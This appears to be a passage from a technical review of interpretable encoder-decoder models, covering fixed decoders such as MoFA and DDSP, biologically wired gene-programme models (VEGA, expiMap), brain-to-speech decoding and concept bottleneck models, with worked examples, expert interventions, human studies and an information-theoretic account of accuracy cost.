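A fixed decoder determines what each number does to the output, but more than one set of numbers may fit a given input. In MoFA's renderer, the colour of a point is its reflectance multiplied by the light. Skin that reflects 30% of the light, lit at a strength of 1.0, gives a pixel value of 0.30, and so does skin that reflects 60%, lit at a strength of 0.5. Dark skin in bright light and light skin in dim light can therefore produce nearly the same picture and nearly the same loss. The background of the photograph might show how bright the light was, but the loss doesn't reward the encoder for using it.

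The penalty on unusual faces applies to reflectance but not to lighting, so it favours average skin in unusual light over unusual skin in average light. This is wrong for someone whose skin really is much darker or lighter than the average of the scans. The penalty on reflectance is also about 600 times weaker than the one on shape, so it may have little effect in practice. Tewari and colleagues report errors in geometry, pixel colour and landmark position, none of which would reveal whether the network had confused skin colour with lighting.

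Size and distance are ambiguous too, since a face twice as large at twice the distance looks the same through a pinhole camera. In the test on rendered faces, Tewari and colleagues corrected for position and overall size before measuring the error, so the 4.5 mm figure doesn't include errors in either.

DDSP's formula has an exact ambiguity of this kind. The frequencies 220, 440 and 660 Hz are the first three harmonics of 220 Hz and also the second, fourth and sixth harmonics of 110 Hz. A code with a pitch of 110 Hz and no odd harmonics can therefore give the same sound as a code with a pitch of 220 Hz. This may be one reason an encoder has trouble learning pitch without a pitch tracker.

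Another problem arises when the decoder models the world inaccurately. If it cannot produce the correct output, the encoder can only find the parameters that give the smallest error. For example, the overtones of a stiff string are slightly higher than exact multiples of the fundamental. Suppose such a string sounds at 220, 441, 663 and 886 Hz. An encoder that minimised the total squared error between these frequencies and the first four multiples of its estimated pitch would report 221.2 Hz, which is too high. MoFA's renderer has no beards, glasses or hands, so the encoder can only imitate a beard by darkening the skin or changing the shape of the jaw. Tewari and colleagues report that the method fails when there is facial hair or an object in front of the face.

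Adding the missing part to the decoder can help. The violin recordings contained the echo of the room, which blurred the boundaries between notes in the measured loudness. Engel and colleagues added a reverberation step after the synthesiser, and the overall level A then rose and fell clearly with each note. They could also switch the step off to remove the echo, or apply it to a recording of someone singing. This works only if people know what is missing, and they can't tell from a low loss, because wrong parameters can produce a good copy.

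### Why some structure or some labels are necessary

Without labels or a known decoder, the ambiguity gets much worse. Engel and colleagues cite *Challenging common assumptions in the unsupervised learning of disentangled representations* (Locatello et al., 2018) to support the view that a network needs strong built-in assumptions to learn variables that each describe one aspect of the data.

A small example shows why. Suppose two independent quantities, size s and brightness b, determine a picture, and both follow the standard normal distribution. Now define two new quantities:

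u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2

The mixtures u and v are also independent and follow the standard normal distribution. A decoder that receives them can recover size, s = (u + v)/√2, and brightness, b = (u − v)/√2, and then draw exactly the same pictures. Nothing in the pictures shows whether the code should hold size and brightness or the two mixtures, and infinitely many other mixtures would work equally well. The same problem arises with other continuous variables, because one can convert them to normal ones, mix them in this way and convert the results back.

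The structure of the code alone does not fix its meaning. In *Inducing Interpretable Representations with Variational Autoencoders*, Siddharth, Paige and colleagues (2016) divided the code for handwritten digits into a ten-valued variable for the digit and a continuous variable for the writing style. They note that without labels, the variables are not guaranteed to take on these roles. The ten-valued variable could instead represent slant, for example. A few labels are enough to fix the roles. With ten labelled examples of each digit among 60,000 training images, the encoder misclassified 12.2% of the test digits, and with 100 of each it misclassified 4.2%.

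Labels can also take little work to produce if a computer creates the differences between images. In *Interpretable Transformations with Encoder-Decoder Networks* (2017), Worrall, Garbin and colleagues train a network on pairs of images related by a known transformation, such as a rotation by 30 degrees. The encoder turns the first image into a code, a fixed step rotates parts of this code by the same 30 degrees, and the decoder must produce the second image from the result. Rotating the object then corresponds to rotating those parts of the code, while the length of each part stays the same and can describe what the object is. The method also handles changes in size and lighting direction, but it only works for variables that someone can change by a known amount.

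### Decoders wired by biological knowledge

Biologists have no program that computes the state of a cell, but they have databases of gene programmes. These are lists of genes that work together, for example in the response to a virus. In *VEGA is an interpretable generative model for inferring biological network activity* (2021), Seninge, Anastopoulos and colleagues use such lists to decide which connections the decoder may have.

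VEGA's input is the activity of several thousand genes in a single cell. The encoder is an ordinary deep network that estimates one number per gene programme, and the decoder is a single layer that reconstructs the gene activities from these numbers. The decoder connects a programme to a gene only if the database lists the gene as a member. Training sets the strength of each permitted connection, and the rest stay at zero.

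Suppose gene P belongs only to the antiviral programme, gene R only to the cell division programme, and gene Q to both. The trained antiviral weights are 2 for P and 1 for Q, and the trained division weights are 0.5 for Q and 3 for R. In a cell with an antiviral activity of 1.5 and a division activity of 0.2, the decoder predicts 2 × 1.5 = 3.0 for P, 1 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.6 for Q, and 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 for R, which a change in antiviral activity cannot affect.

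This wiring rules out most of the mixtures that make unlabelled codes ambiguous. If the code held the sum and difference of the two activities, the decoder would need to connect each mixture to all three genes, but the wiring taken from the database lacks some of those connections. Seninge and colleagues also require the weights to be zero or positive. Otherwise the network could reverse the sign of an activity and all its weights without changing the output, so a high number might mean that a programme was off.

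Overlapping programmes remain a problem. If two lists contain nearly the same genes, the wiring hardly distinguishes them, and the network may arbitrarily use only one. To reduce this, Seninge and colleagues randomly switch off some of the code's variables during training, so that the network cannot rely on just one of them. They also recommend adding up to 16 variables connected to every gene. These considerably improve training and let the model reconstruct genes that appear in no list, but the added variables have no prescribed meaning, so the decoder again has a side channel.

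VEGA recovered many effects that biologists would expect. In blood cells treated with interferon, a protein that triggers antiviral defences, the interferon programme separated treated from untreated cells. VEGA also found increased breakdown of the amino acid tryptophan in certain immune cells. Earlier work had described this effect, but a standard statistical test on the same data missed it. Across 97 cancer cell lines, the drug trametinib lowered the activity of a cell division programme, as expected from its known mechanism. The most convincing check used MKI67, a gene that is active in dividing cells but wasn't on the list for the cell division programme. In developing brain tissue, the programme's activity explained 64% of the variation in MKI67. Other biologists have since used VEGA routinely, for instance to score 50 programmes in 157,984 connective-tissue cells in *A systematic characterization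 of fibroblast subtypes and heterogeneity*.

Seninge and colleagues report that the restricted network performs slightly worse than a fully connected one. When they left one type of treated cell out of training, the network reconstructed it only marginally less accurately than when they included it. They are more critical of the decoder's single layer, which limits how well VEGA can predict a cell's response to a treatment. Because the connections are fixed, training also can't correct them where the database is wrong or doesn't fit the tissue.

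expiMap, which Lotfollahi, Rybakov and colleagues (2023) present in *Biologically informed deep learning to query gene programs in single-cell atlases*, loosens the wiring. A programme may acquire genes that aren't on its list, but each such connection incurs a penalty, so only useful ones survive. Another penalty switches off programmes that are redundant or contribute little. A biologist therefore shouldn't take a switched-off programme as evidence that the process is absent from the cells. When new data arrive, expiMap can also add programmes that no database lists.

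To test this, Lotfollahi and colleagues left B cells (a type of immune cell) and the main programmes for B cells and interferon out of the initial training. They then added data with B cells and interferon-treated cells, along with the B-cell gene list and three empty programmes. The B-cell programme ended up with 84 active genes. Of these, 66 came from its list, and the other 18 included nine known B-cell markers. One of the empty programmes captured the interferon response. However, *Supervised discovery of interpretable gene programs from single-cell data*, which presents a competing method, points out that expiMap cannot add genes to a programme under its default settings, which most of its published demonstrations used.

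Lotfollahi and colleagues also applied expiMap to two patients with severe COVID-19 and found antiviral programmes whose activity in T cells and monocytes differed between severe illness and recovery. Two patients are too few to establish a general pattern. In mouse pancreas data, they used the programme scores to help name a small group of cells that automatic labelling had left unidentified.

Lotfollahi and colleagues compared expiMap with unrestricted networks on how well they combine data from different laboratories, not on reconstruction error. In five human tissues, expiMap was competitive. On the interferon data, it scored 0.68 for removing differences between laboratories, while an unrestricted network scored 0.47. After the researchers removed the five most relevant programmes and retrained the model, it wrongly mixed treated with untreated cells, so the good result depended on the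 biological knowledge in the decoder.

### From brain signals to speech

When the input and output are different kinds of data, a fixed decoder can be combined with automatically generated labels. *A neural speech decoding framework leveraging deep learning and speech synthesis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to reconstruct speech from brain activity. The 48 participants, who had electrodes on the surface of the brain as part of treatment for epilepsy, each spoke 50 different words over 400 trials. The encoder converts the electrical signals into 18 speech parameters per time step, including pitch, loudness and the formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth that distinguish vowels. A synthesiser converts these parameters into a spectrogram, a chart of sound intensity at each frequency and moment.

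*Distributed feedforward and feedback cortical processing supports human speech production* describes a synthesiser of this type. One path produces vowels and nasal sounds by passing a harmonic tone at the given pitch through filters set to the formants. A second path filters random noise to produce sounds such as "s" and "p", and a mixing number sets the balance between the two paths at each moment.

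Chen and colleagues first trained a separate speech encoder, together with a few adjustable values in the synthesiser, to reproduce recordings of each participant's voice, which gave them reference parameters for every recorded word. They then trained the brain encoder on two losses, one for the difference between the spectrograms and one for the difference from the reference parameters. The second loss works like a concept loss, except that a network supplied the labels. They argue that the small number of parameters and the guidance from the reference parameters make it possible to train on each person's limited brain recordings.

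Chen and colleagues measured accuracy by correlating the spectrograms of the actual and reconstructed speech. Their best network averaged 0.806, compared with about 0.6 or lower for earlier linear methods, though those were tested on different data. Restricting the network to past and present brain signals, as a speaking aid would require, gave 0.797, which wasn't significantly different. Results were similar for words absent from training, and for electrodes on the right side of the brain, where the correlation was 0.790. The last result might matter for people who lose their speech after damage to the left side, but all participants could speak, and the researchers say the method still needs testing in such patients.

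Among the parameters, pitch matched its reference best, with a correlation of 0.889, and loudness worst, with 0.571. The first two formants reached 0.812 and 0.883. These figures measure agreement with the speech encoder, so they would not reveal the encoder's own errors. A high correlation between spectrograms also doesn't show how many words a listener would understand.

In 2025, the same group published *Transformer-based neural speech decoding from surface and depth electrode signals*, which keeps the speech parameters and the synthesiser but shares one brain encoder among several participants. Because electrodes sit in different places in each person, this encoder also receives their locations. A 2026 paper, *High-fidelity neural speech reconstruction through an efficient acoustic-linguistic dual-pathway framework*, uses one path to predict acoustic features and another to predict words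 for a text-to-speech program, then combines the results with a voice-cloning step. With 20 minutes of brain recordings per person, the system reached a word error rate of 18.9%, and its speech received an average rating of 4.0 out of 5. These figures measure intelligibility and perceived quality, so they cannot be ranked against Chen and colleagues' correlations.

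## What can an expert inspect and change?

When the numbers between the encoder and the decoder have known meanings, an expert can compare them with the input and overwrite any that look wrong. Replacing a predicted concept value and recomputing the output is called an intervention. Only the decoder runs again, using the new value and the unchanged ones.

### One knee, from wrong finding to corrected grade

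The following example is invented. It uses the ten findings and four-level scale from Koh and colleagues' knee model, but its decoder is a weighted sum with made-up weights to keep the arithmetic simple.

A radiologist opens an X-ray that the model has graded 1 on the scale from 0 to 3. Six of the ten findings are at zero. The other four are all on the inner side of the knee:

| Finding | Weight | Encoder's value | Adds to grade | Radiologist's value | Adds to grade |
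|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint space narrowing | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| Bone spurs, thigh bone | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Bone spurs, shin bone | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Sclerosis, shin bone | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Constant | | | 0.20 | | 0.20 |
| **Grade** | | | **1.14** | | **2.10** |

She disagrees with the first row. The encoder detected almost no narrowing, but to her the gap between the bones is clearly too small. She changes the score to 2, and the grade rises from 1.14 to 2.10, or from 1 to 2 after rounding.

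This places the error in the encoder, as in Buza's debugging argument, because the grade came out right once the finding was corrected. If she had accepted all ten values and still thought the grade too low, then either the decoder weighs the findings badly or the X-ray shows something the ten findings leave out, such as a cyst. Mistakes can also cancel out. If the encoder had missed the narrowing but greatly overstated the bone spurs, the grade might have been correct, and only someone who read the findings would have noticed a problem.

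She can also enter values she doesn't believe, to learn what the grade depends on. Setting the narrowing to zero gives 0.90, which still rounds to 1, so the original grade hardly depended on it. Koh and colleagues stress that such an experiment changes only a value inside the model. It shows what the model would have predicted for a different list of findings, but not whether widening the joint would help the knee.

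### Corrections by an oracle

Koh and colleagues tested interventions without radiologists, using a program called an oracle that replaces a concept's predicted value with its annotated one. For the knees, they ranked the findings by how much correcting each one alone improved the grades on separate data, then corrected them in that order for every X-ray. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the root mean squared error of the grade (the square root of the average squared error) from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

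Correcting all ten findings helped the independently trained model most, because its decoder had learned from true values. Corrections made the joint model with λ = 0.01 slightly worse, since its units no longer matched the findings well.

When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer decoder with a single linear layer, the models were about as accurate as before, but corrections helped them less. The researchers say they don't know why. Good task accuracy and good concept accuracy don't guarantee that a model responds well to corrections, so anyone who wants such a model has to test for this directly.

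Interventions on the bird models were more awkward because the sequential and joint decoders take raw scores, and no particular score means "certainly present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of an attribute's training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They corrected related attributes together, so that one query settled all the wing colours, and left attributes of hidden body parts unchanged. They needed several queries to reduce the error much, partly because they chose the groups at random and many were probably irrelevant to the bird in question. The joint model that passed on probabilities responded better to corrections than the one that passed on scores, although it was less accurate without them.

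These experiments show that the decoders can use correct values, but not that an expert would supply them. The oracle is never wrong, whereas a doctor may misjudge a finding or overlook the one that needs changing. However, Koh and colleagues note that most of the oracle's knee values came from a single radiologist, and that networks similar to theirs match the consensus grade about as well as individual radiologists do. One radiologist working with the model might therefore outperform either alone, but they add that showing this would take careful studies with people.

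Most later medical papers still use an oracle. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) corrected every wrong finding in three kinds of cancer image. This raised the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, by 0.011 for breast masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for nodules. The paper calls the workflow idealised because it assumes someone already knows which predictions are wrong.

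*NeRD* (2026) reports a "Clinician Intervention" experiment on skin images, but the corrections came from the dataset's annotations. Correcting an average of 2.26 concepts per case in 73 cases raised diagnostic accuracy from 80.76% to 85.82%. The experiment corrected only cases that the model had misdiagnosed, so no correction could turn a right diagnosis into a wrong one. In a clinic, nobody would know in advance which cases those were.

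Which concepts an expert corrects also matters. In *TRACE* (2026), a model that assesses how brain tumours respond to treatment, about five corrections produced most of the gain when the most influential concepts were corrected first. Even correcting concepts to their true values can worsen performance. In *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound* (Bunnell et al., 2024), the most extensive correction strategy lowered the AUC from 0.863 to 0.839.

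### Could one read the concepts from an ordinary network?

Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on several layers of their end-to-end models to test whether these models had already formed the concepts, which would make a bottleneck unnecessary for inspection. The probes recovered the concepts less accurately than the bottleneck models did. On the knees, the best probe had an average concept error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. The researchers had rescaled the findings to have the same spread, so always predicting the average value would give an error of about 1. The correlation between predicted and true findings was 0.72 for the probe and 0.84 for the bottleneck. On the birds, the probe got 9% of the attributes wrong and the bottleneck 3%.

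They also probed a self-explaining neural network, which learns its own concepts and is trained to keep them interpretable. Its error on the knee findings was also 0.68. A more powerful, non-linear probe might have recovered more, but it would then be unclear whether the network had represented the finding or the probe had computed it.

Even a perfect probe would only let the radiologist read the model's internal state. The probe estimates "bone spur" from many units, each of which also carries other information, and there is no obvious way to alter those units while changing only the information about the spur. She could learn that the model had probably represented a spur, but she couldn't easily test whether the grade depended on it.

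### What remains hidden

The radiologist in the example can see that the encoder put the narrowing at 0.4, but not why, because the encoder is still a deep network that turns pixels into numbers. Naming its last layer doesn't explain the layers before it. She can only judge the value by looking at the X-ray herself.

The decoder may also be hard to read. A weighted sum of ten findings has eleven trained numbers, and each point of narrowing adds the same amount to every patient's grade. Koh and colleagues' knee decoder has two hidden layers of 50 units and about 3,150 trained numbers. The effect of narrowing can then depend on the bone spurs, so the result of a "what if" experiment on one knee may not hold for another. But an expert can explore this decoder far more thoroughly than a network that takes pixels, because it has only ten inputs. If each finding had four levels, there would be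 about a million combinations, and a computer could try them all. A linear decoder is easier to understand, but it benefited less from corrections in Koh and colleagues' tests.

### Does the encoder look at the right part of the image?

An encoder can output the right concept value for the wrong reason. For example, it might predict a black wing because it has identified the bird as a crow from its beak. The usual test is a saliency map, which traces a prediction back through the network and marks the pixels that contributed to it. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, report that earlier saliency-map studies found encoders using irrelevant pixels. Those studies all used the bird photographs, with their species-level labels.

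Furby and colleagues suspected that inaccurate labels were the cause, so they built a dataset with accurate ones. Each image shows three playing cards, the concepts are the 52 cards of the deck, and the output is the rank of the hand in three-card poker. When the combinations of cards varied widely, 70–80% of the positive relevance for most concepts fell on the correct card. For a network trained without concept labels, the figure was 30–40%, about what an even spread over the three cards would give.

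They then made a version with only eleven cards and one fixed hand per class. The two and four of hearts now always appeared together, so an encoder could report both after recognising either one. For most concepts, the relevance no longer fell on the right card. The exceptions included the four of clubs, which appeared in two different hands. The labels were still accurate, so accurate labels aren't enough. The training images must also show the concepts in different combinations.

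The results for chest X-rays were less clear. Furby and colleagues trained encoders on 13 observations, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and compared the saliency maps with outlines drawn by two radiologists. At best, just under 40% of the relevance fell inside the outlines. This isn't directly comparable with the card figures, since an outline may cover only a small part of the image. The labels were also poor, because software had extracted them from written reports and the researchers had counted uncertain findings as present. Still, a doctor who assumes that the encoder relied on the same parts of the image as she would will often be wrong.

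*Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Two radiologists independently examined saliency maps for medical test images and agreed that the highlighted regions matched the intended findings. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with outlines, because approving a highlighted region is easier than marking the same region unprompted.

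### A measure of inspectability

In *Semantic Bottlenecks*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021) cite research showing that many methods for drawing saliency maps do not reflect what the network computes. They need no such method for their street segmentation networks, because each channel of the bottleneck is already a map that they can lay over an annotated image. They propose the area under the inspectability curve (AUiC) as a score for how well the channels match human concepts.

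The calculation starts with one channel and one concept. Suppose an image has 100 pixels and a wheel covers 10 of them. The channel exceeds a threshold at 12 pixels (the active area), 8 of which are on the wheel. Since 14 pixels belong to the wheel, the active area or both, the overlap is 8/14, or 0.57. Losch and colleagues compute the same ratio for the pixels outside the wheel and those outside the active area, which gives 86/92, or 0.93, and average the two ratios to get 0.75. In practice, they add up the pixel counts over all images before dividing. Including the second ratio keeps the score from favouring large concepts.

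They repeat this for different thresholds and for every concept in an annotated collection, and keep the channel's best match, m. The AUiC is then

AUiC = 2 × ∫ s(t) dt, for t from 0.5 to 1

where s(t) is the share of channels whose best match is at least t. This is the same as giving each channel 2(m − 0.5) points, or none if m is below 0.5, and averaging over the channels. The wheel channel would contribute about 0.5. The scale starts at a match of 0.5 because a channel that is never active gets 0 for a small concept's own pixels and almost 1 for the rest, which averages to about 0.5.

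Losch and colleagues compared the 70 named channels with a second kind of bottleneck, in which the channels have no prescribed meaning but training pushes them to be either on or off:

| Bottleneck | Compared with | AUiC of original network | AUiC with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named parts and materials | 729 varied concepts | Under 0.05 | Up to 0.2 |
| No prescribed meaning | 19 street classes | About 0.05 to 0.1 | About 0.6 |

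The named channels scored higher than the original network at every layer and on all three annotated collections tested, but a score of 0.2 is far from a perfect match. The score also uses whichever concept fits a channel best. One channel trained on hair, for example, had a match of 0.55 with hair and 0.57 with whole persons, so it would be scored on its match with persons. A channel's match with its own label is a better test of whether the label is accurate.

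The unnamed channels have the higher score, but it comes from matching classes such as road, building and person, which the network is supposed to output. A channel that already matches "building" gives a correct preview of the output but explains little about how the network arrived at it. The unnamed channels did have a clear advantage in stability, which Losch and colleagues measured as how little the match changes when the threshold moves. Stability was about 0.94 for the unnamed channels and at most 0.10 for the named ones, whose weaker activations often respond to other things. Neither score involves people, so a high value doesn't show that anyone would understand the network better or catch more of its mistakes.

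### What people do with the concepts

In an early experiment, Bucher, Herbin and Jurie (2018) asked people to find a model's mistakes. Their system, presented in *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks*, describes a photograph in words and uses only this description to predict which of 80 kinds of object the photograph contains. Participants saw 1,000 photographs with their descriptions. For each object, they marked whether the description omitted it, mentioned it when it was absent, or got it right.

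| | Actual errors | Errors flagged by people | Flagged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed objects | 614 | 379 | 308 |
| Invented objects | 588 | 485 | 213 |

People overlooked most of the failures. By Bucher and colleagues' counts, they found 43% overall, with half of the missed objects and 36% of the invented ones, although Bucher and colleagues write that people identified half of the failures. About 60% of people's flags were correct. An automatic detector did worse, finding 36% of the failures with 42% of its flags correct. The experiment had no group that saw the photographs without the descriptions, so it cannot show how much the descriptions helped.

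The number of concepts limits what people can check. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) that participants preferred to see no more than 32 concepts. The knee model's ten findings are well within this limit, but the bird model has 112 attributes. The limit of 32 is what participants said they preferred, and the number they can use well may be lower.

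*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of concept models as decision aids, with 705 members of the public. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow. Each participant judged ten items with one of four levels of support. The model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" in an email or "striped chest" on a bird. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of the ten.

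| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In the email study, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with no support. In the sparrow study, only the two kinds that included concepts reliably helped. Across all participants, however, neither study found a significant difference between showing the concepts and showing only the answer. Concepts did help with the emails that the model got wrong, where people who saw them alongside the answer judged 68% correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

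About a third of the participants who could edit the concepts never did. Without them, accuracy on the sparrows with editable concepts was 86%, a barely significant improvement on the 79% for the answer alone. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to edit may be more attentive. They argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because leaving out the same kind of participant made no difference on the emails. It may still be part of it, and a result that is barely significant after dropping a third of a group needs repeating.

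Participants were more likely to change wrong concept values than right ones, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones. On the emails, where whether a message sounds urgent is more a matter of opinion, they changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones. Participants who edited also rated the model slightly lower on one of eight questions about trust, perhaps because they had seen it misread the input.

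Editing has worked better where users themselves decide what the right value is. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier recommender of text documents in which letting people change the concept values improved recommendation accuracy by 20–47%. Users of such a system know what they want to read, so they are a nearly perfect source of the correct values.

There is much less evidence from specialists. Furby and colleagues recruited 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology, who each diagnosed ten images as either melanoma or a harmless growth. They saw the model's answer, which was right for seven of the ten images, and 22 concepts they could adjust with sliders. Seven participants made 93 interventions in total. About half looked like corrections and the rest like tests of how the model would react. These seven participants were right 78.6% of the time, and the five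 who didn't use the sliders were right 78.0% of the time. With so few people, the study could have detected only a very large difference, and it had no group that worked without the model.

Most of the participants' changes left the concept values at least as accurate as before, but the model's diagnoses generally did not improve. Only 14 of the 93 interventions changed the model's answer. Furby and colleagues suggest that the decoder gave weight to different concepts from those the doctors thought important. An oracle that corrects the most influential findings first avoids this problem, which may be one reason simulated corrections look so much better than real ones.

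The doctors agreed with the model's first answer 65.6% of the time on images where they intervened, close to its accuracy of 70%, and 81.8% of the time on the other images. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that interventions help people trust the model to the right degree. However, the doctors chose when to use the sliders, and may have used them mainly when they already disagreed with the model.

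In a second study by the same group, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model's advice. Seeing the concepts improved their play compared with seeing only the suggested move, but intervening had no significant effect. Only 23 of the 52 players who could intervene did so.

Several recent medical designs leave part of the radiologist's role to future work. In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026), one radiologist defined the 11 concepts and their links to six diagnoses, and the paper calls a formal evaluation by radiologists an important next step. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* does not yet let radiologists choose and correct the findings, and leaves this to future work.

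## How much accuracy does the constraint cost?

A decoder that receives only the specified representation cannot use anything the representation leaves out. The effect on accuracy depends on how much the omitted details would have helped to predict the output, and information theory gives an exact expression for that.

The expression uses log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct output. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A model that gives the correct output a probability of 1 has a loss of 0 bits, and one that gives it a probability of ½ has a loss of 1 bit. Let X be the input, Y the output and C = g(X) the representation. The conditional entropy H(Y|C) is the average uncertainty about the output that remains for someone who knows C. The best possible decoder gives each output its true probability given C, and its average loss is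 exactly H(Y|C). A decoder with access to the whole input could get down to H(Y|X). Because the encoder computes C from X, knowing C adds nothing for someone who already knows X, so H(Y|X) equals H(Y|X,C). The cost of the constraint is therefore

H(Y|C) − H(Y|X) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C) = I(X;Y|C)

The last term is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information X provides about Y once C is known. It is never negative, and it is zero only if nothing else in the input would improve the prediction.

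Suppose the input is two independent fair bits, *a* and *b*, the output is *a* AND *b*, and the representation holds only *a*. The input determines the output, so H(Y|X) is zero. With only the representation, the output must be 0 if *a* is 0, but it equals *b* if *a* is 1, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Each case occurs half the time, so the constraint loses an average of 0.5 bit of information about the output. The best decoder is always right in the first case and right half the time in the second, for an accuracy of 75%. A decoder that ignored *a* and always answered 0 would also reach 75%, since only one input in four gives a 1. Knowing *a* therefore doesn't improve accuracy, although it reduces the uncertainty about the output from 0.81 to 0.5 bit.

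C is the encoder's output, so the drop in accuracy includes the effect of the encoder's mistakes as well as missing concepts. Leakage, where a concept's value carries information beyond that concept, can make the drop look smaller than it should. For example, with a soft code, the encoder could output 0.90 for concept a when a is 1 and b is 0, and 0.95 when both are 1. A decoder could learn to tell these values apart and reach 100% accuracy by using information about b from a value labeled only as a.

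A decoder that is too simple reduces accuracy further. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives the example of an output that is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts determine the output, so I(X;Y|C) is zero, but a decoder that compares a weighted sum with a threshold can get at most three of the four combinations of concepts right.

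### Why the constraint can also help

The formula compares the best possible decoders, whereas training has to find a good one from a limited number of examples. Concept labels can make the search easier, as they did for TraNet. Koh and colleagues work out the size of this benefit for linear regression. In their setting, the input is a list of d numbers. Each of k concepts is a weighted sum of these numbers plus random noise with variance σ_C², and the output is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². They compare an end-to-end regression with an independently trained bottleneck by their excess error, the amount by which a model's mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples n grows, the ratio of the two approaches a limit that satisfies

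excess error of bottleneck / excess error of end-to-end ≤ ((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers, an output noise of 1 and a concept noise of 0.1, the right-hand side is (0.01 + 0.1) / 1.1 = 0.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error.

The bottleneck model has lower excess error because it learns only ten weights from the noisy outputs, and learns how to use the 1,000 input numbers from the much cleaner concept labels. For large n, the end-to-end model's excess error is about d(σ_Y² + σ_C²)/n, which is 0.011 with 100,000 examples. The bottleneck model's decoder contributes at most kσ_Y²/n, or 0.0001, and its encoder dσ_C²/n, or 0.001. If the concept labels were as noisy as the outputs, the bound on the ratio of the bottleneck model's excess error to the end-to-end model's would rise from about 0.1 to about 0.5.

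Two assumptions favour the bottleneck. First, the output depends on the input only through the concepts, so the concepts omit nothing relevant to the output and I(X;Y|C) is zero. Second, the bottleneck is trained on two datasets of n examples, one for the encoder and one for the decoder, while the end-to-end model is trained on one. Doubling the end-to-end model's data would halve its excess error and raise the bound in the example from 0.1 to 0.2. The analysis explains how a bottleneck can outperform an end-to-end model, but whether it does on real images depends on how much the concepts leave out.

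### Measured errors

Koh and colleagues measured how the constraint affected accuracy on their knee X-rays and bird photographs. The knee error is the root mean squared error on the four-level scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | Knee grade error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
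| End-to-end | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| End-to-end, with concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the knee task, the joint and sequential bottleneck models did better than the end-to-end model, by more than the variation between training runs. On the bird task, every bottleneck model did worse than the end-to-end model, the joint one by 2.4 percentage points and the independent one by 6.5.

The network in the last row of the table is a fairer comparison in one respect, because it learned from the same concept labels but had no bottleneck. Its knee error of 0.425 is close to the bottlenecks' 0.418, so most of the improvement on the knees probably came from the extra labels. On the birds, learning the concepts as a side task reduced the end-to-end error to 16.2%. The joint bottleneck's error is 3.7 points higher than that, compared with 2.4 points higher than the end-to-end error without the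 side task.

The sequential knee model needed only about 5,300 of the 21,340 training X-rays, a quarter of the data, to match the end-to-end model. There was no comparable saving on the bird task. The joint model was slightly more accurate than the end-to-end model when photographs were scarce, but the other two bottleneck models were less accurate than the end-to-end model at every amount of data.

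Koh and colleagues also tested whether a bottleneck helps when the test images differ from the training images. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In training, each species had its own type of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. In testing, they shuffled the backgrounds among the species, so robins might appear on a grassy plain. The end-to-end model misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottlenecks and 49.6% for the sequential one. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so it appears against many backgrounds in training, and the encoder is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

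The bottlenecks still misclassified almost half the birds. This is unsurprising, because every training photograph of a species had the same attribute labels and the same kind of background, so an encoder could partly infer the attributes from the background. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to give the same protection.

### Side channels and concept embeddings

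If the concepts omit something important, a designer can give the decoder a second input that carries it. Debot and Marra show that many published designs share a structure in which one network predicts the concepts, another computes a side channel z from the input, and the decoder uses both. The designs differ mainly in the form of z, which can be a list of unnamed numbers, a single number added to the decoder's score, or a choice among logical rules that the decoder applies to the concepts.

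Concept embedding models build the side channel into the concepts themselves. For each concept, the network computes a probability ĉ and two lists of numbers, z₁ for "present" and z₂ for "absent". The decoder receives the mixture

z = ĉ z₁ + (1 − ĉ) z₂

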